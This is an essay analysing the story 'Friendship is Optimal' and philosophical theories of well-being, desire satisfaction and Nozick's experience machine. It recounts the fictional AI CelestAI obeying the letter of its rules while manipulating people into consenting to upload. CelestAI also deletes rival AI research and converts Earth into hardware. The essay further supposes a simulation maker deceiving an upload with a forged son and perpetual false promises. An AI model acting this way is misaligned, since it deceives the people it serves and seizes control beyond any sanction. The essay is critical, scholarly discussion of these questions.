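# Is a simulated afterlife that satisfies your values through friendship a good outcome?

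## What does the story promise, and why do its readers disagree?

A writer using the name Iceman published the science-fiction story *Friendship is Optimal* online in November 2012. It is fan fiction for *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*, an animated television series about ponies in a land called Equestria. In the story, an artificial intelligence copies people's minds into a computer, where each person lives more or less forever in a version of Equestria arranged around what they care about. The copying destroys the body, so to anyone left behind it looks much like death followed by an afterlife. Readers disagree about whether this is a paradise or a nightmare. Their disagreement involves old philosophical questions about what makes a life go well, what it takes for a person to survive, and whether a companion made to order can be a friend.

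### Uploading and well-being

*Uploading* means copying the structure of a person's brain and running the copy on a computer. The resulting mind is called an *upload*. A human brain has roughly 86 billion nerve cells, and what a person remembers, knows and wants seems to depend on how those cells connect and how strongly each one acts on the next. If a machine recorded all of that, and a program computed how every cell would respond to the others, the program should behave as the person would have. Nobody has uploaded a human being, and even matching behaviour wouldn't settle whether the upload feels anything, or whether it is the same person or a replica with the same memories. The story assumes that uploads feel, and shows them enjoying themselves, getting bored and sulking.

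An upload lives in a simulated environment called a *constructed world*. Whoever builds and runs that world is its *maker*, and can control everything the upload sees, hears and touches.

*Well-being* is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. A life can be useful or admirable without going well in this sense. For example, a doctor who works to exhaustion during an epidemic may live admirably even though her life goes badly for her. Hedonists hold that well-being consists in pleasant experience, while desire theorists hold that it consists in getting what you want. A third group of philosophers holds that certain things, usually including knowledge, love and achievement, are good for you even if you neither want nor enjoy them.

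An instruction to "satisfy values" is ambiguous, though it sounds like the desire theory. It could mean giving people *felt satisfaction*, the experience of having what they value, or *fulfilment*, which requires that what they value is actually so, whether or not they know it. For example, a mother values her son's safety, but he drowns at sea and a kindly neighbour forges letters from him for the rest of her life. She has felt satisfaction without fulfilment. If the son had lived and she had received a false report of his death, her value would have been fulfilled even though she grieved. The maker of a constructed world could forge the son himself as well as his letters.

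### From a game to an afterlife

In the story, Hasbro, which owns My Little Pony, notices that the series has an unexpected adult following and commissions an online game, *Equestria Online*, from Hofvarpnir Studios. Hanna, who runs the studio, is one of the world's leading experts on artificial intelligence. According to the fan-written wiki TV Tropes, an AI named Loki that she made for an earlier game began to show signs that it would try to take over the world, and the studio had to switch it off. Hanna thinks a badly designed AI could destroy humanity, and the pony game gives her the chance to build a benign one first. She names it CelestAI, gives it the appearance of Princess Celestia, who rules Equestria in the cartoon, and sets it one goal, which is to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies.

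That goal doesn't confine CelestAI to a game or set a point at which people have been satisfied enough. Through a screen, CelestAI can reach a player for a few hours a day. When a person's whole mind runs on its hardware, it knows everything that person values and can work on satisfying those values all the time. So it invents uploading, negotiates a deal with Hasbro to offer the procedure to the public, and receives customers at places called Equestria Experience centers. Many of the early customers are terminally ill.

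CelestAI also eliminates potential rivals. A depressed programmer has built an AI that is about to release an artificial plague that would pull every human face into something resembling a smile, and CelestAI destroys it. CelestAI then finds and deletes the online copies of Hanna's research, and talks the programmers who could build another such machine into uploading. The smile plague is a crude version of making people happy, and readers have to decide how much CelestAI's far subtler version really differs from it.

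### The rules

CelestAI works under restrictions that Hanna programmed, and it keeps to their wording.

CelestAI may upload people only if they consent, in speech or in writing, and it may not coerce them. But the consent need not be informed, and its definition of coercion does not cover arranging a person's circumstances until they say yes. It seldom lies outright, because people who caught it lying would stop trusting it. Instead, it leaves things out and chooses its words carefully.

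The procedure destroys the human body, and the person wakes as a pony. This requires some changes to the mind. New arrivals can immediately move on four legs, know the right social gestures, and find other ponies physically attractive. CelestAI sometimes changes the world instead of the mind. For example, ponies are vegetarian, so it provides plants that taste like meat for people who miss it.

Each person gets a separate world, a "shard", which CelestAI designs for that person's benefit, including its inhabitants. Shards can run at different speeds and can connect, as one character's coffee shop occasionally does to a friend's shard. Everyone has perfect health. An accident that would otherwise be fatal leads to a hospital visit and some pain, pregnancy is painless and takes three months, and nobody becomes pregnant without wanting to. Uploads can still suffer mentally, though CelestAI does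 its best to lessen this. CelestAI also aims for more than comfort. David, one of the main characters, arrives with no idea how to use his unicorn's horn and has to learn magic from scratch, almost certainly because he values learning that way.

Most of the other inhabitants of a shard are minds that the maker creates to be a particular person's companions, called *made friends* here. They are content with their lives and act willingly, and they exist to help satisfy someone's values. Iceman has said outside the story that CelestAI values them and humans equally.

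Beyond the changes that come with the new body, CelestAI alters a mind only if the person deep down wants the change and agrees to it aloud or in writing. It can raise intelligence, improve memory, remove boredom, or directly change what an upload values, which is called *value editing*. Value editing is less distinct from the ordinary arrival procedure than the rule suggests, since that procedure can already make a man desire ponies when he didn't before. Uploads may also die if they ask to and CelestAI is convinced that death would satisfy their values.

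The last issue is whose values count. Hanna had to write a definition of "human", and CelestAI applies it literally. The test seems to be whether a creature's brain is structured like a human's, and CelestAI treats anything that fails as raw material. Much later and far away, it finds a six-limbed species that passes, and it persuades them to upload too.

### David and Lars

Two characters show how the rules work on ordinary people. David is lonely and has had no luck dating. In the game he meets Butterscotch, a painfully shy mare whom another pony keeps bullying. He points out that she could block the bully instead of putting up with him or fighting back, and he agrees to be her friend. The game raises his kindness score by two points. CelestAI has not yet named his character, so Butterscotch learns that her first friend is called "Unnamed Unicorn #14". At this stage she is a puppet, one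 of the many characters that CelestAI operates.

CelestAI then uses David's loneliness to persuade him to upload. It tells him that women at college chase a minority of bad boys and that people have lied to him all his life by saying that girls want someone nice. TV Tropes contributors note that the story presents this as something that persuades David, not as the truth. He uploads and becomes Light Sparks. CelestAI gives Butterscotch her own neural network, so that there is somebody for him to love, and revises parts of her past, including the constant bullying. They become a couple. Light Sparks studies magic and collects the points that CelestAI awards for satisfying moments. Once, he compares two awards and wonders whether an intellectual breakthrough will really make him four times happier than very good sex.

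Lars is a harder case. He cares about money and status, thinks ponies are for girls, and goes along with the uploading deal because it will pay and he can claim the credit. The deal does pay, but as people leave for Equestria, there is less and less for his fortune to buy, and he complains to CelestAI that he can't spend it on making himself happy. After drinking, he agrees to upload at one of the centers. As Hoppy Times, he is miserable for the first month, until he asks CelestAI to change him so that he enjoys being a pony. He then spends most of his time getting drunk and having sex, in a shard with close to a hundred mares for every stallion.

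David wanted company and things to learn before he uploaded, and he still wants them afterwards. It hardly matters whether we judge his outcome by his *prior values*, those a person held before death or uploading, or by his *later values*, those the uploaded person holds. For Lars it matters a great deal, because he despised ponies before he uploaded and would have been appalled to know that he would become one and like it.

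The story describes other arrivals more briefly. Rachel, a girl whose mother abuses her, runs away to a center and becomes a pegasus filly named Almond Tart. Hanna herself uploads and becomes Princess Luna, Celestia's sister. Outside, ordinary life gets worse because the people who did necessary, dreary jobs have left, and this drives more people to leave. Within a few decades only one man remains, and he dies without CelestAI ever persuading him. CelestAI then converts the Earth and everything still living on it into computing hardware, and moves on to the rest of the galaxy and to other galaxies. Equestria runs for hundreds of millions of years, and very few of its people tire of it.

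### How readers took it

Iceman wrote the story among people who already argued about such machines. He circulated a draft on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and artificial intelligence, and thanked the readers who helped edit it in his notices there, which are listed with his later post *Politics Is Upstream of AI* (2016). He submitted the story on 13 November to FIMFiction, an archive of My Little Pony fan fiction, where it appeared the next day. He wanted, among other things, to draw attention to AI safety. He also let other writers use the setting, and they have done so often. The best-known of their stories is probably *Caelum Est Conterrens*, whose Latin title means roughly "heaven is terrifying".

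In *MLP*, a long review of the cartoon and its fans, the essayist Gwern reports that the story split its readers quite evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a particularly horrifying dystopia. This is one well-placed observer's impression rather than a poll result. He cites as typical a reader who expected life in the story's Equestria to be hell but still rated it above the real world.

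On their page of reactions to the story, TV Tropes contributors list it under "Misaimed Fandom", because some people needed to be told that it was cosmic horror and not a wish come true. They are probably right about what Iceman intended, but an author can set out to write a warning and describe something that would be good for the people in it. The readers who would sign up may have understood the plot well. The contributors also disagree among themselves. Their summary of the story describes the ending as a downer, but elsewhere describes the plan to upload everyone as relatively benevolent.

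The story's author, Iceman, no longer supports it as a forecast. In *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), Iceman wrote that no AI system existing at the time looked like CelestAI, because none tried to maximize a utility function, a fixed formal measure of how good each outcome is. Whether anyone will soon build such an AI doesn't affect whether the afterlife would be worth having.

### Three different questions

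"Is it a good outcome?" can mean three things. It can mean whether life in the shard goes well for one person, such as David or Lars. It can also mean whether the outcome is good for everything the event touches, including the made friends, the man who refused, and whatever was living on the planets that became hardware. Or it can mean whether the outcome is better than the alternatives, and a dreadful outcome may still be the best one available. In that sense, the reader who expected hell could prefer it to our world without contradicting himself.

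A reader can consistently give different answers to these questions. They may think that Rachel is far better off as Almond Tart and that the end of the story is a catastrophe. A post titled *Friendship is Optimal*, on the discussion forum of the Eldraeverse, a science-fiction setting with its own benevolent machine gods, argues that the humans in the story are absurdly lucky compared with most people who tinker with building gods. Most of them go on existing, as minds recognisably descended from what they were, and have their values satisfied. The writer would still want tighter rules on consent, and ethical constraints.

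How good CelestAI's offer looks depends heavily on the alternative. For a terminally ill patient, the alternative to uploading is death within months. For Rachel it is living in her mother's house, though a competent social worker could also have gotten her out. David might have met someone if he hadn't uploaded. Hanna sees her alternative as an AI like the one with the smile plague, but TV Tropes contributors object that she was rich enough to build whatever AI she thought necessary and never needed to tie it to ponies. CelestAI looks much less like good luck when compared with the AI she could have built. By the time Lars gives in, the alternative is a world that CelestAI has half emptied. CelestAI has made its offer better than the alternative partly by making the alternative worse, so the comparison is very weak evidence that the offer is good.

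The first question is whether life in a shard is good for the people who live it. If it is bad for them, there is little to offset a dead Earth, and comparing this future with others becomes a choice among disasters. CelestAI's answer is that it satisfies their values.

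## What does it mean for an uploaded person's values to be satisfied?

Suppose a mathematician called Ada uploads and leaves a grown son behind. Above all, she wants her son in the outside world to do well. She also wants to prove a theorem she has worked on for years, have close friends, and play the cello. In the constructed world she proves the theorem, plays most evenings, and has friends she adores. Every Sunday her son appears on a screen and tells her cheerfully about his job. But the man on the screen is a copy that the maker runs for her benefit. Her real son lost his job soon after she left, and he is miserable.

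Whether the maker has satisfied Ada's values depends on what counts as satisfying one. We can weight each value by how much it matters to her, using invented weights of 0.4 for her son, 0.3 for the theorem, 0.2 for the friends and 0.1 for the cello. With these weights, Ada would be torn if she had to choose between her son's doing well and having both the theorem and the cello. We can then give each value a mark from 0 to 1 for how well it is satisfied, multiply each mark by its weight, and add up the results. A total of 1.0 means that she has everything she values, but there is disagreement about how to decide the marks.

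### Four measures

*Felt satisfaction* scores each value by how fully Ada experiences having what she values. She feels relieved and proud on Sundays, and she delights in her theorem, her friends and her cello, so all four values get full marks and her score is 1.0.

*Belief* gives a value a full score if Ada believes it is satisfied. The philosopher Chris Heathwood defends this measure. His *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006) counts a "subjective desire satisfaction" whenever a person wants something to be true for its own sake and, at the same time, believes that it is true. The stronger the desire, the more the satisfaction is worth to the person. Ada believes that her son is thriving, so she scores 1.0 again.

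Under *fulfilment*, a value counts in full if what Ada values is actually the case, whether or not she knows it. Her value concerning her son now adds nothing to her score, and the other three add up to 0.6. That score assumes that her companions, who were made to order, are really her friends. If a companion made to order can't be a friend, she scores 0.4.

*Known fulfilment* requires that the thing is so and that Ada knows it. She knows about the theorem, the friends and the cello, so her score is the same as for fulfilment. These measures differ in two variations of the story. In one, the real son finds work and recovers, but nobody tells Ada, who is still watching the copy. Her belief that he is thriving is now true by luck, but it isn't knowledge, because she would have believed it even if he hadn't recovered. In the other, there is no copy and the son has been fine all along, but a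 garbled message has convinced Ada that he is ruined.

| Measure | Ada's case | Ada's case, if made friends don't count | Son recovers, Ada still watches the copy | Son thrives, Ada thinks he is ruined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt satisfaction | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Belief | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Fulfilment | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Known fulfilment | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Felt satisfaction and belief agree in every column. Heathwood thinks they agree in general, because he thinks pleasure just is the subjective satisfaction of desire, which would make the best version of hedonism and the best version of the desire theory the same theory. But some cases seem to separate felt satisfaction from belief. Ada might finish her proof, know that it is correct, and feel flat. On Heathwood's account, she must have stopped wanting the proof by the time she had it. This is sometimes true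 of people who finish long projects, but it's not obvious that it always is. Or the maker might give her a glow of triumph while she knows the proof has a hole in it. She may want the glow and have it, but wanting the glow is different from wanting the theorem. A maker that can stimulate a brain directly could produce as many such cases as it liked, so it's safer to keep the two measures apart.

The belief measure is very plausible as an account of happiness. Heathwood develops such a theory in *Happiness and desire satisfaction*, similar in its fundamentals to one by the philosopher Wayne Davis. Both sides can accept that Ada is happy and still disagree about whether being happy in this way is enough for her life to be going well for her.

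Heathwood also subtracts the strength of each desire that a person believes is unfulfilled. Subtracting desires that are actually unfulfilled would give Ada 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, or −0.2 if her friends don't count. Subtraction doesn't change the order of the outcomes here, but it can make a life's score negative, which matters when comparing an upload's life with no life at all. The scores without subtraction are enough for comparing ways of treating Ada.

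### Why should getting what you want be good for you?

Belief, fulfilment and known fulfilment all belong to the desire theory of well-being or close variants of it. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2016) describes the standard version, in which a desire is fulfilled if the desired thing happens, even if the person doesn't know about it or feel anything. This is the fulfilment measure, and the belief measure departs from it.

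The theory is attractive partly because people want many things besides pleasure, such as truth, privacy and solitude. If Ada has what she wants and thinks her life is good, it seems arrogant to tell her that it's a poor one because it lacks enough pleasant experience. The theory also fits the philosopher Peter Railton's principle that whatever is good for a person must connect with something they would find attractive, at least if they were rational and aware. It's hard to believe that Ada benefits from something that will never appeal to her.

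People who think that friendship and knowledge are good for everyone will object that the theory makes them good only for people who want them. Heathwood replies that nearly everybody does want them, which explains why they look like universal goods, and that it is at least as plausible that the rare person with no interest in them wouldn't benefit from them. If that's right, a maker needs to find out what each person wants rather than have a correct list of the good things in life, and it can build a different world for each person.

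The drawback is that the theory has to accept whatever people turn out to want. The political philosopher John Rawls imagined a gifted person whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in parks and well-trimmed lawns. A simulation's maker could satisfy him completely by giving him a lawn. Lars, who spends eternity drinking and having sex in a shard full of mares, raises the same worry. A desire theorist can say that Lars is missing things he would enjoy more, but not that drink and sex are bad for him because they are unworthy of him.

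### Which desires are values?

CelestAI is instructed to satisfy values, but many of a person's desires are not values. A value is something a person wants for its own sake, goes on wanting, and would mind ceasing to want. At midnight Ada may want cake far more than she wants to play the cello. By morning she has forgotten the cake, and if she never wanted it again, she wouldn't feel that she had lost part of herself. Heathwood's theory doesn't distinguish values from other desires. It counts everything a person wants for its own sake, weighted by how strongly she wants it. A maker who followed the theory exactly might find it easier to raise a person's score by satisfying cravings than by satisfying a desire to prove theorems.

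Desire theorists generally don't count getting what you want as a benefit if you want it only as a means to something else. In one of Heathwood's examples, a woman wants snow in the mountains only because she is going skiing there. She has to cancel the trip, so the snow does her no good when it falls. Ada's Sunday calls are partly like this. She enjoys them for themselves, but she also wants them because she learns from them how her son is, and she can't learn that from a copy.

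Another of Heathwood's examples complicates the rule. A father wants top marks on his son's report card. His son gets them, and this seems good for the father even if he wanted them only as a sign of something else. Perhaps his underlying desire was for his son to do well at school, and the card was how he found out. If so, a forged card would be worthless to him on the view that the desire must actually be fulfilled, but as good as a real one on the view that he only has to believe it is.

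People also want some things because they are badly informed. Heathwood gives the example of someone who longs for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that they have developed a severe allergy to cherries. *Informed desire* theories instead count what people would want if they knew and vividly appreciated all the relevant facts, except facts about what is good. Critics usually object that nobody can work out what a fully informed person would want, but a maker that can run a copy of Ada's brain and show it anything might be able to.

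But it could then give Ada things she has no use for. The philosopher James Griffin pointed out that you would do him no favour by giving him caviar now, even if he would want it once he fully appreciated the taste, because he would first need to train his palate. Similarly, an Ada who knew all the music in the world might prefer the viola da gamba to the cello, but the actual Ada wants her cello and would find it replaced with an unfamiliar instrument.

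The usual repair is to ask what the informed Ada would want for the actual Ada. She would probably want her to keep the cello. Heathwood objects that an informed self might look down on the ignorant one and wish her ill. Requiring the informed self to aim only at the actual person's good doesn't help, because then we need to know what that good is before we can use the theory to find out. His own answer to the cherry pie is simpler. Eating it is good in itself for the person, who very much wants it, but bad for them overall, because being ill will frustrate many of their other desires. This keeps people's actual desires as the standard and still gives the maker a reason to hide the pie. It seems the better approach for Ada too, whose trouble is that she is misinformed about her son's condition. More information would change what she believes about him, but it wouldn't change her wanting him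 to do well. (Whether informed desires should limit value editing is another matter.)

### The stranger on the train

Even if we count only lasting desires for things in themselves, we may still include too many. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger who has a disease believed to be fatal. He feels sorry for the stranger and strongly wants them to be cured. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit ever hearing of it. If fulfilled desires always benefit the person who has them, this recovery makes Parfit's life go better. He found that implausible, and most people seem to agree, since the recovery benefits the stranger rather than Parfit.

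Parfit suggested counting only desires about one's own life, and admitted that it may be unclear what this excludes. If the fact that Ada's son is doing well is about his life rather than hers, that value no longer counts. Her remaining weights add up to 0.6, and she scores all 0.6. The maker would have a perfect result whatever happened to her son, and wouldn't need the copy. One could keep the value by describing it differently, for instance as wanting to be a good mother to him, which is about her. But a parent who wants their child to be well usually cares much more about the child than about their own record as a parent. Heathwood thinks the whole approach is mistaken, because many desires that aren't about our own lives are important too.

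Heathwood proposes counting a satisfied desire only if the person is aware that it is satisfied. Parfit never hears that the stranger recovered, so the recovery adds nothing to his well-being. But awareness in the ordinary sense requires truth. Nobody can be aware that Ada's son is thriving when he isn't. Taken at face value, then, the proposal requires known fulfilment. Heathwood's official definition requires only that the person believe the desire is satisfied, which also excludes the stranger's recovery but lets the copy count. The stranger case gives us a reason to require that people know what has happened to the thing they care about, but no reason to ignore whether it has actually happened.

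Griffin argues that something can affect your well-being even if you don't know about it. If someone cheats you out of an inheritance you never expected, you are worse off even if you never find out. But he also worried that people's desires range so widely that fulfilling many of them can't plausibly affect their well-being. The philosopher Shelly Kagan illustrated this worry with a lover of prime numbers who hopes that the number of atoms in the universe is prime. Even if it is, and he has hoped so devotedly for fifty years, it seems absurd that the number of atoms makes his life better.

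Ada's son falls somewhere between the inheritance and the atoms. His misery changes nothing that she sees or hears. But she raised him, she plans her week around his calls, and she takes those calls to be time spent with her son. Whether they are depends on his real condition. This makes his misery look much more like a misfortune in her life than the stranger's illness does in Parfit's example. So a reasonable limit is to count a value when it plays a real part in how the person lives, even if its object is far away. This limit includes Ada's son and excludes the atoms, but it is vague, and people will apply it differently to someone who gives half their income to strangers they never meet.

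### Satisfaction with a whole life

Adding up separate values may be the wrong approach. We could instead ask Ada how satisfied she is with her life as a whole, as many surveys do, and she would probably say ten out of ten. Theories that identify well-being with *life satisfaction* are based on this kind of answer, which the Happier Lives Institute, a well-being research organisation, describes as a judgement about how well one's life is going. Hedonism is based on feelings instead, and the desire theory on wants.

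In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), the philosopher L. W. Sumner defended a view of this sort, in which well-being is *authentic* happiness. To be happy is to be satisfied with your life, which involves both finding it rewarding and judging that it meets your standards. Your happiness is authentic if it is informed and autonomous. It is informed if there is no fact you don't know that would change how you respond to your life. It is autonomous if the standards you judge by are your own and not the result of indoctrination or manipulation.

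If Ada were told about the copy and said that the last ten years were a fraud, then on Sumner's view her satisfaction wasn't informed, and she has been doing less well than she thought. But she might say that her son is a grown man, that she could have done nothing for him, and that she is glad nobody told her. Sumner would then accept her satisfaction. Fulfilment gives her 0.6 in both cases. Sumner's view treats them differently because it lets Ada decide how much the truth matters.

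His view also reveals a weakness in multiplying and adding the scores, which assumes that the values don't affect each other. On that assumption, her son's ruin lowers Ada's score by 0.4 and leaves the theorem worth 0.3. But a mother who learned that her son had been miserable while she worked on the theorem might no longer care much about having proved it. If so, 0.6 is too high. The scores are useful for seeing how the measures differ, but they aren't actual measurements.

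Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) argues that life satisfaction theories have the same implications as what Parfit called the global desire theory, and may be identical to it. The global theory counts only desires about one's life as a whole, or a large part of it. In a constructed world, the difference between counting all desires and counting only global ones could be very large. A maker that adds up all desires could keep Ada busy with a thousand easy puzzles, each of which she briefly longs to solve. Ada might prefer twenty years of frustration followed by one proof, and a maker following the global theory would give her that even if it satisfied far fewer desires in total.

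Whether the two kinds of theory agree about Ada depends on whether her global desire is satisfied. The life she wants as a whole includes a son who is well, and she wrongly judges that she has that life. Her desire is satisfied if her own judgement is enough, but not if that judgement has to be informed. The choice between belief and fulfilment therefore also applies to desires about a whole life.

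### What a maker can learn from a brain

Suppose the maker can read Ada's brain perfectly, and uploads really do have feelings. It then knows what she feels on Sundays, that she believes her son is thriving, and how much she cares. It can compute her felt satisfaction and her belief score to any precision, but it can't compute her fulfilment.

Suppose Ada watches the copy on Sunday afternoon in two situations, with her brain in exactly the same state, *b*, in both. In *w₁* her real son is thriving, and in *w₂* he is miserable. Any score that depends only on *b* must be the same in both situations, but Ada's fulfilment is 1.0 in *w₁* and 0.6 in *w₂*. So no such score can equal her fulfilment, however detailed the scan or sophisticated the program. The score has to depend on both *b* and the situation *w*. A scan of Ada's brain can show what she wants for her son, including much of what she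 would count as his doing well, but finding out whether he is doing well requires checking on him.

The theorem is different because it doesn't depend on anything outside. The maker can read the proof in Ada's memory and check each step. It can also inspect every part of her cello playing, which happens on its hardware. Whether she has close friends depends partly on her companions' minds, which the maker can also read, and partly on what friendship is, which the maker can't learn by scanning them.

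A. C. Pigou, a founder of welfare economics, thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness. Heathwood recounts that Pigou couldn't measure these directly, so he proposed to measure them through people's desires and how much they would pay to satisfy them. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated satisfied preferences as welfare itself. A maker that reads brains would have the opposite problem. It could measure states of consciousness easily but would find the outside world hard to check, so it would be tempted to promise people that their desires would be fulfilled and then measure only their feelings.

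### What each measure would have a maker do

A maker that cared only about whether Ada felt satisfied would not need the Sunday calls. It could produce her relief, her pride and her triumph at the theorem directly, without waiting for her to prove anything. By providing a copy of her son, the maker is already taking some account of what she believes.

If the maker went by belief, it would have to keep the copy convincing for as long as Ada lived, which might be for ever. It would have reasons to stop her mail and to steer her away from other uploads who knew her son. It could also make promises. Heathwood's measure counts desires about the future, so it is good for people to believe, year after year, that they will get what they want. The maker could tell Ada that her son will join her next spring, and every winter find a good excuse for a delay. She would score for every day of hopeful waiting.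 A defender of the belief measure can still condemn this, because deceiving people may be wrong even when it does them no harm. But they have to say that it does Ada no harm, and that is hard to accept. (Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, which feeds people any experiences they like, is the famous test of the same intuition.)

A maker that aimed only at fulfilment would find Ada's son a job in the outside world. It wouldn't have to tell her, and if the garbled message had already convinced her that he was ruined, it would have no reason to correct her. She would grieve even though her values counted as fully satisfied. People who want their children to be well usually want to stop worrying about them too, so a fuller list of Ada's values would include peace of mind. Still, fulfilment alone can leave someone suffering because of a false belief.

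Known fulfilment seems to avoid both faults, since the maker would have to help the son and also let Ada find out. It works less well if he is beyond help, because the maker then scores 0.6 whether it shows her a copy or tells her the truth. If the measure also subtracts for frustrations she knows about, as Heathwood's does for those she believes in, telling her lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.2, so the maker would tell her good news truthfully but hide bad news. Ada would be protected if she had a fifth value, wanting to know how her son really is, with its own weight. Plenty of parents have that value, and under either kind of fulfilment a maker would have to count the forgery as a loss.

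### Which measure does CelestAI use?

The wording of CelestAI's goal doesn't settle what it means to satisfy someone's values. Iceman's notice on LessWrong, listed with *Politics Is Upstream of AI*, describes an optimizer written to satisfy "human values", which slightly favors the view that more than feelings matter. CelestAI's behavior is better evidence, but it supports more than one answer.

Parts of the story suggest that CelestAI computes a satisfaction score from minds alone. According to the TV Tropes page on *Friendship is Optimal*, CelestAI has complete knowledge of each upload's mind and works towards the theoretical maximum of that person's satisfaction. The points that Light Sparks collects look like readings of such a score, but they are weak evidence. According to the same page, they are good only for bragging rights and for nudging people who like to see numbers go up, so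 CelestAI could award whatever number nudged him most effectively.

Butterscotch is better evidence, and her case favours fulfilment. When David uploaded, CelestAI turned her from a puppet into a mind of her own. A convincing puppet would have given him the same feelings and beliefs with less effort, since he couldn't have told the difference. CelestAI's decision to give her a mind suggests that whether David is really loved affects how well his values are satisfied. But CelestAI might instead have created Butterscotch for her own sake, since it values the friends it creates as much as humans, and each new mind gives it another set of values to satisfy. Light Sparks's slow study of magic is similarly ambiguous. He really does learn it, but CelestAI might have needed his consent to plant a false memory of having learned it, and he would have refused.

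CelestAI's treatment of the outside world fits badly with the view that it satisfies values by actually fulfilling them. Many of the billions of uploaded people must have cared about whales, or the forest behind their parents' house, and CelestAI turned all of it into hardware. Perhaps it weighed those values and found that the extra computing power served other values better. But according to TV Tropes, the people inside will probably never realise what is happening to the universe, and if CelestAI goes by what people believe, destruction they don't know about doesn't make their values any less satisfied. Most likely, CelestAI measures satisfaction by what it finds in people's minds, and supplies the real thing inside a shard when that works well.

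CelestAI wants to upload everyone, so Ada's son would probably not stay outside for long. Once he was happy in a shard of his own and able to visit, Ada's values concerning him could be fully satisfied on all four measures. The difficulty arises if he keeps refusing, as one man in the story does until he dies alone on an empty Earth. If that man had a mother in Equestria, a maker that judged her satisfaction by her beliefs had every reason to show her a copy of him, and to keep showing it after he died.

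## Does satisfaction count if the world that gives it is simulated?

The most famous argument that a happily deceived life still lacks something is Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974), published nearly forty years before the story. Nozick imagined a machine that stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You pick two years of experiences from a large library, forget that you picked them, and come out briefly to choose the next two years. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside. In a second version, from 1989, you plug in for the rest of your life.

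### Nozick's argument

Nozick expected most of his readers to refuse, and drew a conclusion from the refusal. In steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Life in the machine would feel better than the life you have now.
2. If how a life feels were all that mattered to how well it goes, plugging in would be better for you.
3. Most reasonable people would refuse, even when thinking only of their own good.
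4. The best explanation is that they care about something besides how their lives feel.
5. The best explanation of so many people caring about it is that it really is good for them.

The argument's conclusion is that felt satisfaction is not all that matters. Its first step is a stipulation, and the second is hard to dispute. The third is a claim about people that a survey can test. The last two are guesses about explanations, and could be wrong even if everybody refused to enter the machine. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, most people also value wealth, but that doesn't mean someone who doesn't value it is making a mistake.

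Nozick suggested three things we might want besides experiences. We want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought there was no fact about whether someone who had spent years in the tank was brave or kind. We also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. He then imagined a "transformation machine" that turns you into whoever you want to be, and a "result machine" that produces in the world any result you would have produced. He thought these would still leave us dissatisfied, because the machines would be living our lives for us.

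The argument counts against the belief measure as much as it does against felt satisfaction, since the person in the tank believes that the novel exists. It doesn't seem to count against fulfilment, because most people want a real novel and the machine doesn't provide one. But some people would be glad to plug in, and a desire theorist apparently has to say that the tank is good for them. Bramble, a philosopher of well-being, questions the usual assumption that the machine is a problem only for hedonists. Nozick wrote in 1989 that connection to reality matters whether or not we desire it, so he would have thought that people who were glad to plug in were missing something too.

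### Testing the refusal

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's original experience machine case to first-year philosophy and marketing students. Of the 79 who answered, 66 (84%) preferred reality. But a third of those 66 gave reasons that the thought experiment rules out, such as a fear that the machine would malfunction.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the case in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked undergraduates who, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education, had no previous exposure to philosophy to imagine being told that they were in a machine by mistake. They could either leave or stay and forget the conversation. In one group of 24, who were told that in real life they were in a maximum-security prison, 21 chose to stay. In another group, who were told that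 they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, half chose to stay.

People often quote the prison result by itself, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy does when it reports that only 13% chose reality. That figure is nearly useless as evidence about the value of reality, since students have an obvious reason to avoid prison. The Monaco result is more interesting because half the students turned down reality even though it came with a fortune. With a group of 24, though, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

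De Brigard's explanation is *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. People want to remain where they are, whether inside or outside the machine, so perhaps neither group cares much about reality itself. The philosopher Basil Smith replied in 2011 that the preference may be rational, because someone who leaves the machine loses everyone they have known, or thought they knew, and has to start again among strangers. In *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), Weijers accepts that Smith's account could explain De Brigard's results and Weijers's own just as well as the bias does.

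Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking students about a stranger called Boris. Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose between them for good, and he will forget that he chose. About 55% of the students said he should choose the machine, compared with 16% who would enter Nozick's machine.

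*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) breaks down that gap of about 40 points. Cleaning up distracting details in the case accounts for 16 points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and giving Boris a past in both worlds for another 12. Choosing for a stranger may also remove some status quo bias, but only the last step isolates that bias, and it explains less than a third of the gap. The bias also can't explain the other 45% of students, who would send Boris back to reality even though he would lose a great deal of enjoyment.

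Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, noticed that Weijers's case compares a very enjoyable simulation with a much duller reality. Someone could choose the simulation for Boris and still think that reality matters, just not enough to outweigh the extra enjoyment. So Rowland gave 81 people recruited online a version in which Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of them chose reality for him. The survey didn't include the option "it makes no difference", which the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* treats as a fatal mistake. But Rowland also asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference. The missing option is a flaw, but I doubt that it produced such a lopsided result.

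Other people seem to matter at least as much as reality does. In surveys that Weijers reported in 2018, 42% of 140 Americans recruited online thought they should accept a permanent place in a machine. Another 101 were told that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own and would be out of contact for ever. Of these, 68% thought they should accept, though they would meet only simulated versions of them. CelestAI's later customers are in a similar position, except that CelestAI can often put them in touch with the real friend. Weijers has also suggested, as a thought experiment, that if every other human were gone we would choose simulated company over real places, though the last man in Iceman's story chooses the opposite.

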